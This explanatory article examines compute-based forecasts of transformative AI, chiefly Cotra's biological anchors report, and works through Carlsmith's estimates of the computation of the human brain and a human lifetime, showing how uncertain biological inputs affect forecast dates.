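# How fragile compute-based AI timelines are: uncertain estimates of biological computation and their effect on forecast dates

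## What a compute-based AI timeline is

A compute-based AI timeline forecasts when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computation developers would need to create it and how much they will be able to buy in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which they can buy enough. When forecasters began to work this way, nobody had built anything close to such an AI, so they could not measure how much computation it would require. They based the estimate on biology instead, using the computation involved in a human brain's activity, a human lifetime, or the whole of animal evolution. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial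 Revolution did.

### Units

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives two machines for scale. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A V100 running at full speed for a day would perform roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP.

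An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the phrase makes large uncertainties sound small. Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, covers four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. A distance of one kilometre multiplied by that factor would reach about a quarter of the way round the Earth.

### Running a model and training it

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Running a network means computing its output for a given input, while training it means finding good weights. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021), a summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. For example, a network learning to tell dogs from cats starts with random weights and guesses which animal a labelled photograph shows. Training then adjusts the weights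 slightly to make the right answer more likely next time, and repeats the process over perhaps a million photographs.

Each of those tries requires running the network, so training takes as much computation as a great many runs. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go, while someone playing against it afterwards needs only enough computation for one. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay on Cotra's report, the blogger Scott Alexander says that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on the sort of machine that runs it would take between tens and hundreds of years. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is some 800 years of work for one V100 at full speed, or about ten weeks for Fugaku.

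The gap between the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it matters a great deal for forecasting. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. The supercomputer Fugaku was already about 400 times faster than that in 2020, but human-level AI did not follow because nobody had the weights for such a model, and finding them would have taken far more computation than using them.

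### The two halves of the forecast

The research organisation Epoch AI, in a guide to Cotra's report, splits her question in two. The first part, the training requirement, is how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. The second, affordability, depends on three trends: computation gets cheaper, better algorithms reach the same performance with less of it, and developers become willing to spend more on a single training run. The cost of training therefore falls while the largest available budget rises, and the forecast is the year in which the budget first covers the cost. Karnofsky estimated that in 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

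Cotra asks when a developer could afford to train a single model, many copies of which would together have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI might arrive sooner through many smaller systems working together, or through a cheaper method that nobody has thought of yet. Epoch AI therefore treats the date for a single giant model as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI.

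Forecasters use computation rather than ideas or data partly because computation has a standard unit and the others do not. Epoch AI also gives historical reasons. Researchers proposed many successful network designs decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. By Epoch AI's account, the compute in use had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Performance also improves with compute in a fairly regular way, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

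None of this proves that compute is the limiting factor. Karnofsky concedes that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and, perhaps most importantly, some way of giving the model a huge number of tries at the relevant task. If that proves prohibitively hard, the year when the compute becomes affordable will pass without transformative AI.

### From matching the brain to training a model

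The earliest compute-based forecasts left out training. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote his first version in 1974. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second for the brain. The machines then available to AI researchers performed 10⁶, but transistor costs were falling a hundredfold every decade. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he figured an effort the size of the Apollo programme could reach 10¹² in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

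By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected anyone to pay for that. He redid the brain estimate, arrived at 10¹³, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would match it in 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate again, to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the steps. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 10⁹ instructions per second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. This time he predicted when a $1,000 computer would match the brain. Although the target was ten times higher and the budget ten times smaller, the date stayed at about 2030 or a little before, because newer data showed computing costs falling faster than he had assumed.

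Moravec's revisions are an early example of this sensitivity. Between his first forecast and his second, the date slipped from the mid-1980s to the 2020s, mostly because he changed his guess about what anyone would be willing to spend. If the cost of computing falls a hundredfold per decade, his tenfold higher brain estimate adds five years, while cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $10,000 adds more than twenty-five.

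The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation with a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computation around 2023. He was too optimistic about prices. At Carlsmith's figure for the V100, $1,000 bought roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of what Kurzweil expected it to buy three years later. Supercomputers passed both men's figures without producing human-level AI, which is a larger problem for "hardware parity", the idea that human-level AI follows once computers match the brain.

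Kurzweil and Moravec each saw part of the problem. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil granted that there was more controversy over whether the software would exist than over whether the hardware would. Moravec described large factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one in a robot, that would do the learning. The maker could then copy the result into any number of cheaper machines. But his forecast date depends only on the price of the cheaper machine.

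Cotra's report focuses on the computation needed for training. Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, studied how much computation would be enough to run a system as capable as a brain, and Cotra used that work as one input in estimating how much it would take to train one. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Estimating training computation therefore quantifies at least part of the software problem, which Moravec and Kurzweil had to argue about separately.

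### Why biology comes into it

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and it is the only example anyone can study. Carlsmith compares it to an old bridge, the only one nearby, that a builder studies to judge whether there are enough bricks for a new one. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough, although a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, and that question has no single right answer. The brain is like the steel bridge because it does not add and multiply numbers the way a chip does.

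Three measures of biological computation enter the forecast:

- The computation of the brain is a rate, in FLOP/s. It suggests how large a model would have to be, and a forecaster can then estimate from experience with smaller networks what training a model of that size would cost.
- The computation of a lifetime is a total, in FLOP: everything one brain performs while a newborn grows into an adult, which Cotra sets at age 32. The thought behind it is that a child's upbringing resembles a training run, and that machine learning might be about as efficient as human learning.
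- The computation of evolution is also a total. It covers the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, on the view that a newborn's brain is far from a blank slate and that natural selection did most of the training.

The lifetime and evolution totals differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. The lifetime total seems too low because it takes the newborn brain as given, and the evolution total seems too high. Karnofsky calls evolution a very conservative basis for a forecast, since machine learning can make much faster progress than the trial and error of natural selection. Cotra built six hypotheses about the training requirement, the "biological anchors" of her title, gave each a probability, and combined them instead of choosing between the two totals. Five rest on these measures of computation alone, and the sixth also uses the size of the human genome.

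### The 2020 forecast and the charge against it

The combined result is a range of dates, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, while Karnofsky rounded it up to about 2055 in his summary. The range is wide even if the inputs are accepted, since the 10th percentile is eleven years after the report and the 90th is after 2100.

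In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post releasing her report, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well". A reader who commented on the post was more positive, comparing her framework to the models climate scientists use rather than to extending a line on a temperature chart. Karnofsky thought the method was the best available but would not put it on a par with climate models, because large numbers of experts have worked on those for decades and Cotra's approach had hardly any history.

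*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the main ways of forecasting human-level AI, calls models like Cotra's "fragile". It says they rely on order-of-magnitude estimates of biological computation, and that "modest parameter changes can shift timelines by decades". It describes this sensitivity as extreme and names estimates of biological efficiency as one kind of input that can move the date that far. The review also objects that nobody has shown that a brain's worth of computation would produce human-level AI at all, a problem that would remain even if every biological figure were exact.

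RAND's review synthesizes other people's work, and it cites Cotra and Karnofsky for the claim about decades. Language models drafted most of the prose, and four researchers directed and checked the work. The review does not test how far the date moves when one input changes and the others stay fixed. It recommends such tests and notes that Cotra's model has had no systematic independent replication.

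In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses with central estimates around 2030, and attribute these shifts to algorithms improving and compute growing faster than the original model assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) likewise points to growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Neither explanation involves a new biological measurement.

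The criticism that compute-based timelines are fragile combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, which few people dispute, is that the biological inputs are very uncertain. The second is that the forecast date responds strongly to those inputs, which depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. At the rate Moravec assumed in 1974, an error of four orders of magnitude in the compute requirement would move the date by twenty years, and at half that rate it would move the date by forty.

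## Estimating the computation of the human brain

The brain does not perform FLOP, so forecasters can only estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith looked for a computer speed sufficient for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software, enough memory and fast enough internal connections. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts, most of whom did not claim to know the answer. He warns that the way he found the experts may have favoured people who expect low figures.

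He used four methods, and two of them gave more than one result.

| Method | Procedure | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the cost of simulating the signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Take the cost of doing the retina's work and scale it up to the whole brain | 10¹² to 10¹⁵, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Take the cost of recognising images and scale it up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
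| Limit | Divide the brain's energy supply by the least energy an operation could use | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Infer computation from how fast the brain moves information around | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method and takes his main range from it.

### Counting signals between cells

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the next neuron fires its own spike.

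The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to imitate the signals between brain cells. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person says or does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The core of the estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes arriving at each one per second and by the FLOP needed to imitate the effect of one spike.

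Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The synapse count comes from estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Synapses are hard to count. They begin to decay soon after death, and each is less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them.

Carlsmith's firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, which often assumed about 100 spikes a second. Recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, but electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith therefore relies mainly on evidence from the brain's energy use. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.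 He estimated the actual average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16. If the true average were 10, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

Unlike the other two numbers, the FLOP per spike is a judgement about how much biology a model can omit. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds a fixed amount, the strength of that synapse, to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes one addition, or one FLOP. The upper figure of 100 allows for effects that this model omits. For example, a spike opens channels that let charge in over about 20 milliseconds rather than all at once, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counted 40 FLOP for this effect in 2010.

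The calculation also counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, commonly once a millisecond. At that rate, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. Counting every time step instead of every spike raises the estimate by three or four orders of magnitude, more than the uncertainties in synapse count and firing rate can change it together. Carlsmith concedes that this choice is "doing a lot of work", but defends counting only spikes because computing the effect of spikes that never came is a waste that better engineering could avoid.

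Two further budgets go on top. A simulation has to work out when each neuron fires, and although the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, the simulation must check each neuron many times a second. Carlsmith prices three ways of doing it:

- The simple threshold rule in artificial neural networks costs about one FLOP. At 100 checks a second it comes to 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain.
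- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, costs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in all.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of differential equations for the flow of different ions through the cell membrane, costs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the brain's tasks require and treats it as the top of the range.

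The other part of the estimate covers learning. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change the strength of a synapse. Simple rules, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. The method that trains most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, and a more elaborate theory of synapses might multiply it by 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which again gives at most 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

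He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, electric fields, and the activity of glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. These are mostly slower or less precisely aimed than spikes, and neurons use far more energy than glia do. But even basic figures about the brain can be wrong. Scientists widely accepted that it had ten glia for every neuron until better counts showed that the ratio was close to one to one.

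The three budgets therefore sum to between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith drops the 3, giving 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because the ranges are too rough for a factor of 3 to be meaningful.

A record of all of a neuron's inputs and outputs during an animal's normal behavior would greatly help with these estimates. When Carlsmith wrote, no instrument could record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, or stimulate them all to see how the cell responds. Even with such a record, researchers would need to know what the surrounding circuit does before they could tell whether a model's errors mattered. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting the common sounds, changes of volume and turn-taking in a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

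### How the errors combine

The ends of the range, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, come from setting all three factors to their lowest values or all three to their highest. Because the factors are multiplied, the widths of their ranges add up when measured in orders of magnitude. The synapse count contributes one, the firing rate one, and the FLOP per spike two, for a total of four.

If the errors are independent, four is too wide, because an overestimate of one factor will often meet an underestimate of another. Suppose that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the errors in the exponents follow a bell curve, and that an error in one factor carries no information about the others. The width of the 90% range for the product is then the square root of the summed squares:

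√(1² + 1² + 2²) = √6 ≈ 2.4 orders of magnitude

The product would lie between about 6 × 10¹³ and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a spread of about 280-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

Carlsmith describes his low and high values as "neither principled nor fully independent", and he does not present his ranges as 90% intervals. Dependence between the factors can narrow or widen the range of the final estimate. Synapses and spikes draw on the same energy supply, so he suggests that a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron might not have enough energy for the higher firing rates. If that trade-off were exact, the errors in those two factors would cancel, leaving only the two orders of magnitude of uncertainty from the FLOP per spike. But the judgements about how much detail a model needs probably err in the same direction, which would widen the range. If synapses perform complicated computations that no shortcut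 can imitate, the rest of the neuron probably does too, and Carlsmith's impression is that experts who favour simple models of one part of the brain tend to favour them everywhere.

By the same arithmetic, measuring the FLOP per spike would be more useful than counting synapses. If the errors are independent, an exact synapse count would narrow the range only from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 2.2, while an exact value for the FLOP per spike would narrow it to 1.4. Estimates of the computation in a human lifetime are about as uncertain, because they multiply the brain's rate by a well-known number of seconds.

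### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. It multiplies the computation the computer uses for that job by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part. This gives an estimate without having to settle how much cellular detail matters.

Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up his figure for the retina, 10⁹ calculations a second, by size. Carlsmith tried other ways of scaling. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the comparison, Moravec's figure for the retina becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain. His retina figure is probably too low, because he counted only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also adapts to different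 levels of light, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

More recent estimates, based on neural networks trained to predict the spikes that the retina sends through the optic nerve, are far higher. A 2019 network by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted salamander cells' responses to natural images almost as well as the cells' responses to other showings of the same images did. The network uses roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, which implies 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole retina, since the optic nerve contains about a million fibres, one per cell. A 2017 network by Eleanor Batty and colleagues, fitted to primate cells, implies about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling these two retina estimates up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

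The networks therefore need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec's programs for the same million fibres. Part of the difference arises because Moravec was estimating the computation for edge and motion detection, while the networks reproduce the spikes themselves. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the functions Moravec left out accounted for such a large gap. The networks' computation also depends on choices that have little to do with biology. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell if its computation is divided among the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, and 10⁷ if one network covers 2,500 cells, the case Carlsmith used. Nobody had established how small a network could be and still predict the spikes well, or how accurate the predictions must be for an animal to see normally.

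The retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. It changes less with experience, and information passes through it mostly in one direction. Moravec argued that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because sight is so important. If so, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computation. But several retina specialists told Carlsmith that scaling up from it was reasonable.

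The visual cortex, which processes what the eyes send, gives another starting point. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do on a standard test, using 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping pace with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The next step is to guess what share of the brain does equivalent work, and how much more a classifier would cost if it were as robust as human vision:

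- If the work takes up 10% of the visual cortex, or 0.1% to 1% of the brain, and a fully human-level classifier costs ten times as much, the whole brain comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
- If it takes up 1% of the primary visual cortex, or 0.003% to 0.03% of the brain, and the classifier costs a thousand times as much, the answer is 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith says he pulled the top multiplier "out of thin air". The share of the brain is an even bigger problem, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, the neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. He compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. There may be no true value for the brain's share, in which case better data would not help. He still takes the result as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low. An estimate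 well above 10¹⁷ requires assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex.

### Using the brain's energy and communication

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. To erase a bit of information is to put it into a known state so that its previous value is lost, and doing so always releases some heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum as *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

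20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

An ordinary FLOP erases information because it turns two numbers into one. If the numbers are eight bits long, each operation erases at least eight bits, and a computer running on the brain's power could perform no more than about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Conventional digital circuits erase about 500 bits when they multiply two such numbers, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

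These upper bounds apply to a computer that performs ordinary FLOP, and the brain may work differently. Carlsmith illustrates this by extending his comparison with the old bridge. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the builders used at most 100,000 pounds, then a brick bridge has at most 100,000 bricks. But a steel bridge might use hardly any mortar and still take more than 100,000 bricks to replace. In theory, a computer can avoid nearly all erasure by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain does something similar, the method fails.

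Several of the experts thought this very unlikely, mainly because the brain's parts waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum. ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, releases about 36 times the minimum when it breaks down, and the brain breaks down at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules a second. If the brain uses at least one ATP for each operation equivalent to a FLOP, then about 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough to match it. The computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that each such operation takes at least ten ATP, which would bring the figure below 2 × 10¹⁹. Carlsmith finds these arguments stronger than the one from erasure, although they hardly use Landauer's principle. They depend on how many FLOP it takes to replace one useful step in the brain, and nobody knows how to measure that.

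The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how quickly information moves around it. By Christiano's rough figures, a V100 chip moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain does. If the brain and the chip strike a similar balance between moving information and computing with it, the brain should perform no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But the same reasoning applied to memory gives a much higher estimate, because storing the strengths of all the brain's synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

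AI Impacts, a research group, made a related estimate that treats the brain as a network that spikes traverse. It multiplied the number of traversals per second by 500 to 600 FLOP, the amount that eight supercomputers performed for each comparable step, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check any of these figures closely and gives them little weight.

### The case for 10²¹

Two estimates near 10²¹ FLOP/s start from the complexity of a single neuron. One is based on a 2020 preprint in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the voltage and spikes of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

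Most of the difficulty of imitating the detailed neuron model with an artificial network came from one type of receptor, called NMDA, through which charge enters the cell in a complicated way. When the receptor's effects were removed, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. This is evidence that simple models miss some of the complexity of real neurons, and the brain's total computation could be even higher if the detailed model is itself too simple.

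The researchers regard the size of their network as an upper bound, however, and expect that a smaller one could suffice. They also aimed for very precise timing, which the brain may not need. A more basic objection is that the computation needed to predict a thing does not measure how much useful computation the thing performs. Carlsmith points out that forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane as a supercomputer. To meet this objection, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figure, though Christiano doubts that a neuron could learn such a task.

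Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, reached 10²¹ in a 2015 essay by multiplying a longer list of factors:

- 86 billion neurons
- 200 time steps a second
- 10,000 synapses per neuron
- 250 for the branches of the dendrites, the tree-like extensions through which a neuron receives signals
- 5 for the recent history of each synapse, and another 5 for the recent history of each branch

He considered the product an underestimate and concluded that runaway growth in machine intelligence was unlikely this century.

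Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches, which counts a separate calculation for every pairing, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches, so the operation counts would add instead of multiplying. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of combining five past moments of the synapse with five of the branch. Together, these changes reduce the estimate by a factor of about 6,000. Most synapses are idle at any moment, and skipping them reduces it by roughly another factor of ten, to about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's main range. This is not an independent estimate, because it keeps Dettmers's other assumptions, but it shows that 10²¹ is not a minimum, and his conclusion about this century depends on its being one.

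Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a similar argument about dendrites. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP and applying a threshold takes perhaps 10 more. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply a threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. A dendritic tree cannot have more branches than inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker when applied to an estimate based on counting spikes, like Carlsmith's. If a program had to recompute every branch at every time step, a neuron with hundreds of branches could need hundreds of times more computation than he allowed.

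The energy figures are evidence against both estimates. To do the equivalent of 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the brain would have to get 5 to 10 useful FLOP from each ATP molecule, whereas Christiano expects it to use at least 10 ATP molecules for each FLOP.

### The case for less than 10¹³

Simulating every neuron may be unnecessary. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. A computer could represent that quantity with a single number. In 2017 Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar reported that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If ten variables could replace thousands of neurons, the computation required would be much lower. Carlsmith did not work out how much lower, and put this question at the top of his list for further research.

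Carlsmith also tried the mechanistic method on a V100 chip, whose speed is known. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand it might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual speed. If an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain were too high by the same factor, the true figure would be 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. The example shows that counting components can overshoot by more than the whole width of Carlsmith's main range, but it does not show that the brain estimates contain such an error, since nobody knows which parts of the brain correspond to transistors.

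Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, within tight limits on size and energy, and could never start over, whereas engineers face none of these constraints. Carlsmith finds the reasons to go below his range more persuasive than those to go above it. He is less persuaded by the fact that some people born without a cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, have kept much of their intelligence, because the cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and some tasks probably depend on it.

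### Why more neuroscience would not settle the question

Even complete data might not reveal how a brain computes. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything. They found patterns but could not recover how the chip processes information. Similarly, researchers have had a map of the connections between the roundworm *C. elegans*'s only 302 neurons since 1986. By 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions, and computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

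A deeper problem is that a perfect understanding of the brain would still leave several numbers with a claim to be its "equivalent" in FLOP/s. Carlsmith separates four ideas that people tend to run together:

- **The least that would do the job.** This is the lowest speed at which any program could match the brain's abilities. It depends on how efficient algorithms can be in principle, and the brain is only one example of a solution.
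- **The least that would do the job in a brain-like way.** The answer depends on how close the resemblance has to be. A simulation of every molecule is surely unnecessary, but a program that copied only the division of labour between the two hemispheres might hardly count as brain-like, and nothing in biology says where to draw the line.
- **The least that people could find.** This is the speed needed by a system that some realistic process of engineering or training could produce.
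- **The brain's own speed, as if it were a computer.** A good definition should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when applied to a V100. Carlsmith did not find one that also gives a single, non-arbitrary number for the brain.

Carlsmith uses four methods to look for a computing speed sufficient to match the human brain, which is easier to establish than the minimum speed required. His probabilities also concern sufficiency. He judges 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough and puts less than a 10% chance on more than 10²¹ FLOP/s being required. His median of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for one particular kind of brain model, not for the minimum that any program would need.

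The speed of a system that people could find is the most relevant of the four for forecasting when developers will train a human-level system. A brilliant program that runs on 10¹² FLOP/s does not bring the date forward if no training method would discover it. Researchers cannot determine from measurements of neurons alone how large a network must be before training produces human-level abilities, because that is a question about machine learning.

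## Estimating the computation of a human lifetime

For the lifetime total, Cotra multiplies the brain's speed by a billion seconds, the 32 years or so that she allows for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate depends little on which part of a lifetime is counted. Stopping at 18 gives 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and counting only sixteen waking hours a day reduces that to 3.8 × 10²³. Starting at conception adds about 2%. These estimates all fall within half an order of magnitude, whereas Carlsmith's range for the brain gives a lifetime total anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

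A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) repeated the calculation with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and got 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so OpenAI had already used three lifetimes of computation on it by the commenter's estimate, but less than a third of one by Cotra's.

### From one lifetime to a thousand

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor that accounts for how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of a child's learning. The median factor is 1,000, which puts the median training requirement at about 10²⁷ FLOP. She writes that she settled on three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily".

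She also gives the factor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail on the high side. She says this distribution expresses a roughly 50% chance that a thousand lifetimes of computation or less would be enough, with the long tail covering larger amounts if it is not.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from a judgement about machine learning, which has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Cotra put the uncertainty in the brain's speed at "a couple of orders of magnitude". If that means a standard deviation of two, and the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 orders of magnitude. A perfect measurement of the brain's speed would reduce this only to 5. It could still move the centre of the estimate, by one order of magnitude for each order by which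 the 10¹⁵ figure for that speed is wrong.

Cotra's most concrete evidence for the factor of 1,000 is the amount of data that earlier models needed. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person would need about 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read that much text. OpenAI Five trained on 200 lifetimes of play in the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play in StarCraft II. None of these models was transformative, and she saw no reason to expect that larger models would need much less data.

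These ratios compare amounts of experience, but the anchor measures computation. GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of text with less than one lifetime's worth of FLOP, because training used only about 3 × 10¹² FLOP for each second's worth of reading, while the brain uses perhaps 10¹⁵. The ratios of computation would match the ratios of experience only if the network used as much computation per second of experience as the brain. In that case the three systems would imply factors of 100, 200 and 10,000, whose geometric mean is about 600. So 1,000 is a fair reading of her examples, provided that a transformative model has to be about the size of a brain.

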